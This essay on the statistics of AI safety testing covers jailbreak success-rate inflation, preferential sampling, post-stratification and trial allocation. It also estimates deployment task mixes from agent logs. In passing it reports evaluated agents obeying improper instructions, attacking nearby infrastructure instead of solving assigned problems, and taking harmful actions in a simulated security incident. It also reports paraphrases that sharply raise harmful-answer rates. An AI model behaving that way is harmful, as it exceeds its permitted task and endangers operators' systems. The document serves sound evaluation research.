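In an adaptive search, each attempt depends on the results of the last. The search may be automatic, or staff may rewrite a scenario over several weeks. OpenAI, for example, tested whether agents would obey improper instructions on a simulated message board, and says it "repeatedly revised" the test to elicit this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in none. The 52% partly reflects how long staff kept revising the test.

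Repeating a request inflates the measured failure rate even when its wording isn't revised. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 89% figure, a request counted as successful if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% figure used one response per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The researchers also sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different grader.

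Such a search also distorts the differences between families. Families with single-attempt failure rates of 0.1% and 1% have a 32% and 98% chance, respectively, of failing at least once in 392 attempts, while families at 1% and 10% become almost impossible to tell apart.

The number of attempts is also a poor measure of the amount of evidence. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial. Variants of a successful scenario also provide less evidence than the same number of independent scenarios. If a suite consists of groups of 25 variants and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.1, it provides about as much information as a suite of independent scenarios 29% its size.

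People can also search through results they already have. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organizing an agent's work on 80 customer-service tasks. On the 40 tasks used for the search, adding a planning and checking step to the model Qwen3-8B raised success by 3.75 percentage points. On the other 40, the gain was zero. The original gain was no basis for adopting the step, though 40 tasks are too few to prove that it is useless. Testing on separate tasks protects against this kind of luck, but it doesn't make the tasks representative. Xu and colleagues limit their method to the types of task in the benchmark and exclude arbitrary deployment traffic.

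### Preferential sampling

Statisticians who work with maps and surveys have studied the same problem. *MCEM and SAEM Algorithms for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2021) gives the example of an agency that places air-quality monitors close to likely sources of pollution, so the average reading overstates pollution in the region. Sampling is preferential if the choice of locations depends on the quantity the analyst wants to measure. Survey sampling is called informative if a person's chance of selection is correlated with their answer. *A Look into the Problem of Preferential Sampling* (Vedensky, Parker and Holan, 2022) treats the two as forms of one problem. It cites an analysis of lead pollution in Galicia, Spain, in which ignoring the choice of locations produced substantial bias and standard errors that were too small.

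Write Y for the outcomes, S for the selection and D for the recorded features that guided it. For given features, the joint probability of outcomes and selection is

f(Y, S | D) = f(Y | D) · f(S | Y, D)

The selection is ignorable if it depends only on the recorded features, because the last factor then doesn't involve Y and the analyst can leave it out. Otherwise the selection is non-ignorable, and a model that omits the last factor will generally give biased estimates.

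Writing more scenarios for risky families is ignorable if the model includes the family and the developer chose by family alone. Writing scenarios to tempt the agent is ignorable only if the developer records the temptation and can also recognize it in real tasks. Keeping the scenarios the agent failed is non-ignorable if the developer discards the other pilot results. In the invented example, both kinds of scenario have the same family label, so conditioning on the label does not change their survival rates of 1% and 65%.

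Post-stratification averages the families' failure rates, weighting each by its family's share of traffic. It assumes that the scenarios sampled within each family are independent draws from one distribution for that family. Selecting scenarios for failure breaks this assumption inside every family. Adding more recorded features to the model may help less than hoped. Vedensky and colleagues describe a simulation in which population density influenced both pollution and the placement of monitors, and including density in the model did little to reduce the bias. In studies of animal populations, recorded features often explain only a small part of the variation, and researchers may not know what drove the choice of locations. Test writers who rely on a feel for what will trip up an agent may likewise not know what drove their choice of scenarios.

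*On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics* (2025) identifies conditions under which some standard methods remain unbiased despite preferential sampling. Oversampling failures also causes no bias if the analyst knows exactly by how much and corrects for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Because they can compute both probabilities, the estimate is unbiased, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. Scenario writers have no such ratio for the scenarios they invent, so they cannot correct their estimates this way.

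### How the bias can run downward

The effects above make the measured failure rate too high, but the same suite can later make it too low. If the developer trains the agent until it passes all 74 kept scenarios, and the agent learns nothing that carries over to other scenarios, the suite will show a failure rate of 0% while the family as a whole still has a rate of 0.44%. Most of that 0.44% comes from the 35 risky scenarios that happened to pass the pilot.

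Developers do train on material close to their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that its tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads) came from the same data as the training, and that they do not show how the model would handle new attacks. OpenAI separated tests from training more carefully for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker model that had supplied no training data wrote half of the fixed jailbreak prompts, and staff built several other tests only after training had finished. The GPT-5.4 card also reports results on challenging prompts alongside results on representative ones.

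Suites also miss failures that nobody anticipated. OpenAI developed one test for GPT-6 Astra after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, were central. The test gives agents a chance to attack nearby infrastructure instead of solving the assigned problem. Anthropic similarly ran newer models in a simulated copy of one of its own cybersecurity incidents. They took harmful actions less often than the original model, but still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. A suite that grows in this way covers past incidents, so its measured failure rate may not reflect a new kind of incident until after one has happened.

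Rewording a request can be enough to make a test result misleading. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target models. The paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the paraphrase most likely to elicit one. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in 8 million to 28%.

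These examples show the worst of 25 paraphrases, so they were selected for failure and we can infer little from them about the average paraphrase. The experiments also used small models that answered single messages without extended reasoning, so the effect on agents could be smaller or larger. Still, the results show that passing a scenario in one wording is weak evidence of passing it in another.

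### Clean results and real traffic

An agent that passes every test in a suite may still fail often in use if the tests don't resemble real requests. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Similarity was measured both by shared distinctive words and by meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. By a different measure of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes that both sample a narrow, partly overlapping region of harmful requests, and that even together they do not indicate what deployment traffic looks like.

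Low similarity in wording does not show how much failure rates differ, so Kaur relies on a logical argument. Let Q be the distribution of test inputs and P the distribution of deployment inputs. A test without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate under Q. But all the failures could lie in a set of inputs that is extremely rare under Q and makes up nearly all of P. The test would then almost certainly find no failures, even though the agent would fail on nearly every real task. Without an assumption linking P to Q, a test without failures therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

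One possible linking assumption is that no kind of input is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test. The deployment failure rate is then at most c times the test rate. Among the four tested families in the worked example, routine code edits have the largest ratio, 3.2 (80% of traffic and 25% of trials). Payments have no finite ratio because the developer ran no payment trials. The assumption would also have to hold within each family, where choosing scenarios because they caused failures, or choosing particular wording, can make some real tasks very rare in the test.

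Kaur notes that the similarity figures are based on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which samples ordinary use, while deployment also includes deliberate attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests could be far from ordinary chats and close to real attacks, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

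### The case for stress tests

People who build stress tests can fairly reply that they weren't trying to measure prevalence. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt testing meant as an "existence proof", where one example of a harmful action is valuable however hard it was to find. Järviniemi and colleagues also accept optimizing a scenario until it produces a failure, if the aim is to show that a safeguard can fail. A developer who learns that an agent can delete a production database has something to fix, even if it would happen only once in a million tasks.

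Representative testing also has a weakness, because it can miss rare failures. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) combines ambiguity, pressure to be useful and the authority to act, which users may rarely meet together. It defends its high violation rates by arguing that long experience of compliant behaviour can make people overconfident. The arithmetic supports this, because if an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, it takes about 30,000 randomly sampled tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

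A well-designed attack can provide evidence much more efficiently. In an illustration by Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much. The advantage comes from the difference between the campaign's two success rates. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones is nearly useless despite its high success rate. Measuring this difference requires trying the attack on models already known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable, and Kaur finds that almost no developers report such results.

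This is a good defence of using stress tests to discover failures and to judge whether an agent is acceptable under attack. It does not justify multiplying the 12% failure rate for strong goal conflict by that family's share of traffic, which is valid only if real tasks in that family fail about as often as the ones the test writers chose.

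## Reweighting family failure rates to the deployment mix

If the agent fails about as often on real tasks in each family as it does on that family's test scenarios, the developer can correct for having tested the families in the wrong proportions. The correction, a survey method called post-stratification, weights each family's failure rate by its share of deployment traffic. In the worked example, it gives a failure rate about one twelfth of the pooled rate. Most of the remaining sampling error comes from routine code edits, the one tested family in which the agent never failed.

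### The estimator

Write wⱼ for family j's share of deployment traffic and pⱼ for the probability that a real task in that family ends in the harmful action. The deployment failure rate is the sum of wⱼpⱼ over all families. The post-stratified estimate replaces each pⱼ with p̂ⱼ, the failure rate observed in the tests:

p̂ = Σⱼ wⱼp̂ⱼ

File clean-up contributes 8% × 3%, or 0.24 percentage points. Credentials within reach contribute 0.075 points, goal conflict contributes 0.06 points, and routine code edits contribute nothing. The sum is 0.375 points, so the developer should expect about 375 failures from the tested families in 100,000 real tasks. These families make up 90% of traffic, and the failure rate within that 90% is 0.42%, compared with a pooled rate of 5%.

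Weighting each trial by its family's share of traffic divided by its family's share of trials gives the same result. The weight is 3.2 for routine code edits and 0.02 for goal conflict. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026), one of several works to point out the link, treats the survey practice of weighting respondents by the inverse of their chance of inclusion as a form of importance sampling. Because routine edits carry so much weight, a single failure in their 200 trials would have added 0.4 points to the reweighted failure rate, more than all 40 observed failures together.

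The correction matters much less if the sample already resembles the population. *Poststratification*, a guide for users of the statistical language Stan, gives the example of a university poll in which 25% of undergraduates, 40% of graduate students and 80% of continuing-education students support a proposal. The poll sampled the three groups in nearly the same proportions as in the student population, so estimated support is about 32% with or without the correction.

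The weights also determine what the result describes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how common AI-generated text is within groups of web pages, then weights those estimates in two ways. Weighting by the number of pages gives the share of all pages that contain such text, while weighting by a measure of link popularity approximates the share among pages a random visitor would see. A developer could similarly weight families by the number of tasks or by the number of people affected, and should report which.

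### Sampling error

If the trials are independent and the shares are known exactly, the variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = Σⱼ wⱼ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/nⱼ

Putting the observed rates into this formula gives a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, which is far too small. Routine code edits carry most of the weight, but the formula assigns them no variance because they had no failures. If their true failure rate were 0.5%, there would still be a 37% chance of all 200 trials passing, and the standard error would be 0.41 points.

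An upper limit is more informative here. Routine code edits make up 80% of traffic, and the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is 1.5%. At that limit, they would add 1.2 points to the overall failure rate, three times the estimated contribution of all the tested families together. With the other families at their observed rates, the total would be about 1.6 points.

A Bayesian analysis can carry the uncertainty through the calculation. Stan draws a set of plausible rates from the fitted model, takes their weighted average, and repeats this many times to get a distribution for the population rate. With a uniform prior for each family, the tested families in the worked example contribute 0.82 points on average, and there is a 95% probability that they contribute less than about 1.6. The average is higher than 0.375 because the distribution for routine code edits can extend only upward from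 zero.

### Three conditions

Reweighting requires the developer to have tested every family that occurs in deployment. The developer did not test payments, which make up 10% of traffic and could add anywhere from 0 to 10 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Reporting 0.42% as the failure rate for all traffic would mean assuming that payments fail as often as the weighted average of the other families. If payments failed at the pooled rate of 5%, they would add 0.5 points, more than the estimated total for all the tested families.

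The test scenarios must also be exchangeable with the real tasks in the same family. The corresponding assumption in surveys is that, among people with the same recorded features, inclusion in the sample is independent of the answer. *Post-stratified importance sampling* calls this assumption non-testable. Keeping scenarios because the agent failed on them directly violates exchangeability.

Finally, the shares must be right. If the developer's share for family j is too high by dⱼ, the estimate is too high by the sum of dⱼpⱼ. When the errors in the shares sum to zero, assigning traffic to the wrong family matters little if the two families have similar failure rates, but it can matter a lot if their rates differ. Suppose file clean-up makes up 13% of traffic and routine code edits 75%, instead of 8% and 80%. The tested contribution then rises from 0.375 to 0.525 points, an increase of 40%.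 The shares usually have to be estimated from a classified sample of real traffic, which introduces its own errors.

### Pooling before weighting

Developers with only a few trials per family may want to partially pool the rates before weighting them, but this can undo much of the correction. If a developer gives every family a Beta(1, 19) prior on its failure rate, with a mean equal to the pooled 5%, each family's posterior mean is the same as if 20 trials with one failure had been added to its data.

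| Scenario family | Observed failure rate | Rate after pooling | Contribution before pooling (points) | Contribution after pooling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous file clean-up | 3% | 3.2% | 0.240 | 0.255 |
| B: credentials within reach | 5% | 5.0% | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| C: strong goal conflict | 12% | 11.4% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| D: routine code edits | 0% | 0.45% | 0 | 0.364 |
| All tested families | | | 0.375 | 0.750 |

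No failure rate changes by more than 0.7 percentage points, but the total doubles. Almost all of the increase comes from routine code edits, whose estimate rises because the prior is centred using tests designed to provoke failures. The unweighted average of the four rates is still exactly 5%, so a developer who looked only at the pooled rate wouldn't notice any change.

The size of the effect depends on the amount of pooling. Each family has 200 real trials and the equivalent of 20 borrowed ones, so its estimate moves one eleventh of the way towards 5%. The weighted average for tested traffic moves by the same fraction, from 0.42% to 0.83%. A stronger prior distorts the estimates more. With Beta(5, 95), equivalent to five failures in 100 trials, the estimate for routine code edits is 1.7% and the total is 1.75 points, which is higher than the 1.6 points obtained by setting routine code edits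 to the upper limit from their own trials.

Partial pooling usually reduces the average error when every family counts equally. Here an error in the rate for routine code edits counts 160 times as much as the same error for goal conflict, so pooling that improves the estimate for a typical family can make the total worse. The prior still affects the estimates without a shared centre. The uniform prior uses no data from other families, but it still gives routine code edits an estimated failure rate of 0.5%, because it has the same effect as adding two trials, one of them a failure. When no failures have been observed, any estimate above zero depends partly on the prior. The developer should therefore report the interval as well as the estimate, and try several priors.

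### Family-level predictors

Adding a family-level predictor, like the temptation feature used earlier, remedies borrowing from the wrong families. If the developer marks the families in which the writers built a trap as adversarially written, the estimate for routine code edits borrows mainly from other ordinary families. Stan adds group-level predictors to a regression in the same way, such as a state's average income, and also includes them in the weighting step so that the two formulas match.

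Suppose earlier tests of other routine tasks found a failure rate of about 0.5%. If we centre the prior for routine code edits on that rate and the priors for the other three families on 6.7%, with the same prior strength as before, the total falls from 0.75 points to 0.44. The estimate for routine code edits falls to 0.05%. That estimate relies on the earlier tests, so it is only as reliable as the evidence that those tasks resemble the new ones.

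Without the earlier tests, routine code edits would be the only ordinary family in the suite. The model could then estimate the effect of adversarial writing only by comparing this one family with the other three, so it could not separate that effect from anything else peculiar to routine code edits. A developer who plans to use such a predictor should test several ordinary families, even if they seem unlikely to produce failures.

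Real clean-up tasks are not adversarially written, so the developer might want to switch the predictor off when calculating the deployment failure rates of families A to C. This assumes that removing the trap lowers the log-odds of failure by the same amount in every family, which is doubtful because OpenAI's approval policy affected transactions and leaks so unevenly. Running ordinary versions of the scenarios in these families would provide direct evidence of the effect.

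### Allocating trials

The variance formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of trials between families. Write σⱼ = √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)) for the standard deviation of a single trial in family j. One more trial in the family reduces the variance of the estimate by about wⱼ²σⱼ²/nⱼ². If this reduction is larger in one family than in another, moving a trial to the first family lowers the total variance. At the best allocation the reductions are therefore equal, which requires

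nⱼ ∝ wⱼσⱼ

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. For rare failures, σⱼ is close to √pⱼ, so if two families have the same share of traffic and one fails 100 times as often, it needs only about 10 times as many trials. If trials differ in cost, each family's number of trials is also divided by the square root of its cost per trial, so a family whose trials cost four times as much gets half as many.

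The developer doesn't know the failure rates in advance and has to start from a guess or a pilot. Using an observed rate of zero would assign routine code edits no further trials, even though the developer needs more trials there. The following allocation of 800 trials uses a guess of 0.5% for this family and the observed rates for the others.

| Scenario family | Equal allocation | Neyman allocation |
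|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous file clean-up | 200 | 146 |
| B: credentials within reach | 200 | 35 |
| C: strong goal conflict | 200 | 17 |
| D: routine code edits | 200 | 602 |

The standard error falls from 0.41 to 0.27 percentage points. Equal allocation would need about 1,900 trials to match this. If all 602 routine trials passed, the upper limit on that family's contribution would fall from 1.2 to 0.4 points.

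Allocating trials in proportion to traffic does nearly as well here, with a standard error of 0.29 points, but it doesn't always. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, simulated a comparison of two systems on four groups of tasks, where the most common group was also the least variable. Compared with equal allocation, sampling in proportion to the target mix raised the variance by 6%, while Neyman allocation lowered it by 9%.

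The best allocation also depends on what else the developer wants from the test. Seventeen trials are too few to estimate the failure rate for goal conflict precisely. Hait considers evaluators who check the results as they arrive and want every group's interval to stay valid throughout. To keep the weighted sum of the interval widths small, they should sample each group roughly in proportion to (wⱼσⱼ)^(2/3). In the worked example, this would give goal conflict about 46 trials and routine code edits about 490.

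Keeping separate intervals requires many more comparisons. In the same simulation, an evaluator who drew tasks at random from the target mix and tracked only the overall difference needed a median of 965 comparisons to identify the better system. The best procedure with separate intervals needed 4,520, although it checked its results less often. A developer who knows the deployment mix and wants only one number can therefore run far fewer comparisons by sampling directly from that mix. If the mix later changes, however, some families may have too few trials to reweight.

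Evaluators can also plan for several plausible mixes. Hait chose an allocation to minimize the largest interval width across three very different mixes. That allocation's largest width was 0.073, compared with 0.079 to 0.090 for allocations designed for one of the three.

None of these rules is suited to discovering new failures, because they would spend most of the budget on routine code edits, where the agent rarely does anything interesting. A developer who wants to find new failures and also estimate the deployment failure rate probably needs a separate budget for stress tests.

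### Multilevel regression and election polls

The combination of partial pooling and post-stratification comes from political polling. Polls often reach too many people of one age or education level, and analysts correct for this by dividing the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a college degree. Each added feature multiplies the number of cells. In Stan's example, four age groups, two sexes, five income groups and 50 states produce 2,000 cells, many with no respondents even in a large poll.

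Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, addressed this problem by estimating the cells together. Their regression gives each age group, state and so on its own effect and partially pools these effects. In the example with 2,000 cells, it has only 61 effects to estimate. The analyst then weights the predicted rate for each cell by the cell's size in the population. Gelman and Little applied the method, now known as multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), to US pre-election polls and compared the estimates with state results. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, repeated the comparison for the 1988 and 1992 elections.

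Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) ran a much harder test in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*. For the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, they asked Xbox users whom they would vote for, collecting 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. Mitt Romney lost the election, but the unadjusted answers implied he would win in a landslide.

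Wang and colleagues sorted the respondents by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote into 176,256 cells, with about two respondents per cell on average. They took the cell weights from 2008 exit polls, so the forecast could have been made at the time, but the shares were four years old. Their regression also included each state's vote in the previous election. This is a group-level predictor, as "adversarially written" is for scenario families. With it, the model pulls the estimate for a state with few respondents towards what the state's past vote would predict instead of towards the national average.

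On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the mean error was 2.5 points and the median error 1.8. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are probably scarce on a gaming platform, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

This is impressive evidence that reweighting can correct a badly unbalanced sample, although it comes from a single election. The result also depended on unusually good features, because party and past vote predict a person's next vote very well. Once the model includes them, knowing that someone is an Xbox user adds less to the prediction. Agent developers seldom have a recorded feature that predicts failure so accurately.

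### Respondents and tests chosen for their outcome

The Xbox users took part because they owned the console and were willing to answer, and any link between taking part and their vote was largely explained by features that the researchers recorded. If a poll instead accepted people because they intended to vote for Romney, weighting by age or state could not recover Obama's support. Keeping test scenarios because the agent failed on them creates a similar problem.

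*Modeling Differential Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Little and Gelman, 1997) works out what a survey can establish when the chance of responding depends on the answer. In its example, 70% of the people approached respond, and 20% of the respondents say yes. The true share is 14% if the other 30% would all say no, and 44% if they would all say yes. A larger sample doesn't narrow this range. If the analyst doesn't know how many people were approached, the data alone cannot exclude any share between 0 and 100%.

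Their formula has a simple form in terms of odds. If people who would say yes are k times as likely to respond as people who would say no, then

true odds = observed odds / k

In a survey k may be close to 1. If k is between two thirds and 1.5, the true share in the example is between 14% and 27%. In a test suite k can be much larger. If the writers were ten times as likely to include a goal-conflict task that ends in failure as one that doesn't, the observed rate of 12% would correspond to a true rate of 1.3%. The test results contain no information about k, so the developer has to find it some other way.

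A developer can correct for the selection of scenarios by keeping the discarded ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, the developer kept 74 with a mean failure rate of 8.8% and discarded 926 with a mean of 0.47%. The developer can treat the two groups as separate cells, run fresh trials on a random sample from each, and weight the results by each group's share of the candidates, 7.4% and 92.6%. The expected result is 1.09%, the correct rate for all the candidates.

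Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used a similar correction in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*. They had language models rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of different invented people and discarded versions that had lost information needed for the answer. The surviving questions no longer had the original mix of difficulty, so the researchers sorted the original questions into ten clusters by how well models had answered them, then reweighted the surviving questions to restore that mix. Past results can therefore be a legitimate basis for weighting, provided that the evaluator knows how large every cluster was before selection.

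### Reweighted scores in AI evaluation

Safety evaluations still rarely include this step. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of binary outcomes, such as pass or fail. They recommend calling such a result an observed frequency, not a probability of harm, and combining it with estimates of how common the tested situations are in real use. By their calculation, two systems that score about the same on a benchmark could pose risks in deployment that are roughly ten times apart.

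Statistical tools for this reweighting appeared in the second half of 2026. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a deployment-weighted score for evaluations in which careful grading is expensive. The evaluator carefully grades a random subset of the test items and collects cheap signals, such as another model's ratings, for all of them. Each item's weight is its type's share of deployment divided by its type's share of the benchmark. The weighted average of the careful grades is the starting estimate. The evaluator then adjusts this estimate for the difference between the weighted average of the cheap signals in the graded subset and that in the full set.

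The cheap signals may be biased, because the adjustment uses only the difference between the two averages, and a constant bias cancels. How much they help depends on how well they track the careful grades. If the evaluator grades a fraction π of the items and the weighted signals explain a fraction R² of the variance in the weighted grades, the variance of the score in large samples shrinks by the factor

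1 − (1 − π)R²

With a tenth of the items graded and half of the variance explained, the variance falls by 45%. This could be useful for evaluating agents, since reading a long record of an agent's actions takes time. But the method improves only precision. Like post-stratification, it assumes that the weights are known and that results for each type of item are the same in deployment as on the benchmark.

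Zhang and colleagues tested a related estimator on eight benchmarks with three models. It estimates a model's accuracy at each difficulty level or question length. On average, its mean squared error was between a fifth and a sixth of the error from using the careful grades alone. They derived the deployment-weighted version mathematically but did not test it on data.

In September, Hait reported reweighted scores for 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with 100 prompt templates. The leading model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7% when every subject counted equally, 79.6% when every question counted equally, and 77.6% when 23 scientific and quantitative subjects counted double. The scores of other models also changed, but the ranking of all 15 stayed the same.

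Weighting could still matter for rankings despite these results. The three sets of weights were close to one another, as Hait acknowledges, and none came from deployment. Reweighting can also reverse the order of two systems only if each is better at something, and the leading model beat the runner-up in all 57 subjects.

Agents' failure rates could easily meet this requirement. Suppose a second agent's true failure rate is half the first agent's in families A to C of the worked example, but 1% on routine code edits, where the first agent's is zero. With equal weights, the second agent looks much safer, at 2.75% compared with 5%. With deployment weights, the tested families contribute 0.99 percentage points for the second agent and 0.375 for the first, so the second agent causes more than twice as many failures in use. A developer who trained the agent against the adversarial scenarios could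 produce this pattern without noticing. Running 200 routine trials would often be too few to reveal it, since the second agent would have a 13% chance of passing them all.

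## Measuring the deployment mix

The worked example assumes that each task family's share of deployment traffic is known. In practice, a developer has to estimate these shares from logs, the stored records of what users asked the agent to do and what it did. The estimates depend on which logs the developer samples, what counts as one task, and how often a classifier puts a task in the wrong family. With a few thousand tasks, sampling error is usually minor, but changes in traffic after the measurement can be a much bigger problem.

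### Operational profiles

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades before AI agents. In 1993 John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described how to test software according to its operational profile. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* defines an operational profile as the complete set of operations with their probabilities, where an operation is a major task that returns control to the system when it finishes. Its example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding product. In slides on the same product, Musa (1999) gives fax calls a probability of 0.15.

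If testers choose operations with the probabilities in the operational profile, the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use without reweighting. But the profile may be wrong, and Musa (1994) examined how such errors affect failures in the field in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*.

The designers of Fone Follower could list its operations because they had built each one. Users can ask an agent for anything in ordinary language, so the agent's developer has to discover the operations from the traffic as well as estimate their probabilities, and can never be sure the list is complete.

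### From logs to family shares

The first step is to sample the logs. Strong goal conflict makes up 0.5% of traffic, so a simple random sample of 2,000 tasks would contain only about 10 such tasks. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a design better suited to rare categories. Pinterest uses it every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Items are more likely to be selected if they have more views or a higher risk score from a separate model. Pinterest then weights each selected item by the inverse of its chance of selection to correct for the oversampling. An agent developer could do the same with a rough score for signs of goal conflict.

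Logs contain names, passwords and business secrets, so developers try to measure the shares without having staff read them. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system for doing this. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from that system, a model first summarizes each chat without personal details. The system then groups similar summaries into clusters, removes clusters with few chats or users, and has a model grade how well each cluster's description protects privacy. *Clio* acknowledges that personal information could still get through if several stages fail together.

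Removing small clusters can also remove rare scenario families. With a minimum of 50 chats per cluster, a family that makes up 0.5% of chats needs a sample of about 10,000 chats to appear, and a larger one if the system splits it across several clusters.

OpenAI uses a fixed list of categories instead of clusters. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to sort requests to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, into categories such as bug fixing, environment configuration and spreadsheets. The model classifies requests by the outcome the user wanted, not by the tools the agent used. This rule also makes sense for scenario families, because the agent's choice of tools is part of the behaviour under test.

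These categories describe kinds of work, whereas safety tests often define scenario families by a temptation. An agent fixing a bug may or may not have credentials within reach. The developer therefore also needs to classify the environment in which each task starts. Suppose operations work makes up 20% of traffic and 5% of those tasks have credentials within reach, compared with 0.6% of all other tasks. Credentials are then within reach in about 1.5% of all tasks.

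The list also needs a category for tasks that fit no tested family. Johnston and colleagues exclude requests labelled "other" from their shares, which is reasonable for describing known kinds of work. But a developer estimating a failure rate should keep them, because they may belong to untested families.

A classifier may recognize a task and still mislabel it if no category fits. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports this problem in a model that graded conversations with a food-ordering agent. The model could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. In 114 conversations, its notes described a fault in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, and it scored 113 of these under brand voice.

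### Published measurements of agent use

Three large measurements from 2026 show what developers can learn from their logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examines tool calls (single actions an agent takes with a tool) by agents that customers build on the company's API. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* covers its coding agent, Claude Code. Johnston and colleagues cover Codex.

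| Measurement | Sample | Unit | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | 998,481 calls, late 2025 to early 2026 | Tool call | Links between calls, small clusters |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | About 400,000 sessions, October 2025 to April 2026 | Session | Scripted runs, development kits, third-party editors |
| Johnston and colleagues, Codex task mix | 4% of outside users, 28 days to June 11, 2026 | Request, averaged by user | Inactive users, requests labelled "other" |

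Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API tool calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. In Claude Code, 26% of sessions fix something broken, 25% build something new and 17% operate software, for example by deploying or configuring it. None of the three studies reports shares for families such as strong goal conflict, so a developer could not use their figures directly as weights.

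The API figures also include other people's evaluations, which Anthropic could not separate from real use. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were evaluations. This could seriously distort the shares of rare, risky task families. If three fifths of the apparent goal-conflict tasks were safety tests, an observed share of 0.5% would correspond to 0.2% in real use.

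### Conversations, tasks and tool calls

The same logs can give very different shares depending on what the analyst counts. Johnston and colleagues measured how engineers at outside organizations split their AI output between Codex and ChatGPT. The average engineer produced 26.8% on Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the engineers' combined output because those who use it produce far more. The first figure weights engineers equally, and the second weights them by output. Johnston and colleagues also report the share of users who make each kind of request at least once, which measures how many people make that request rather than how often they make it.

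For agents, counting tool calls gives more weight to long tasks. In the worked example, routine code edits make up 80% of tasks. If each routine edit took 20 calls and every other task took 5, routine edits would make up 94% of tool calls. A developer who multiplied shares of tool calls by failure rates per task would get 0.11 percentage points for the tested families instead of the correct 0.375.

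The developer can convert shares of tool calls into shares of tasks by dividing each family's share by its average number of calls per task, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Anthropic cannot do this for its API traffic because it cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions.

Sessions also differ from tasks. A typical Claude Code session has about four rounds, and in each one the user sends a prompt and the agent then works. If an agent fails on 1% of requests and the failures are independent, it fails at least once in 3.9% of four-request sessions. The developer can use either rate, but must weight the per-request rate by shares of requests and the per-session rate by shares of sessions.

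A test with one instruction and a clean starting state most resembles the first request of a session. Johnston and colleagues estimate that first requests are more than twice as likely as fourth requests to need over an hour of an experienced person's time. Later requests also build on the agent's earlier work, which such a test doesn't include.

### Correcting for misclassification

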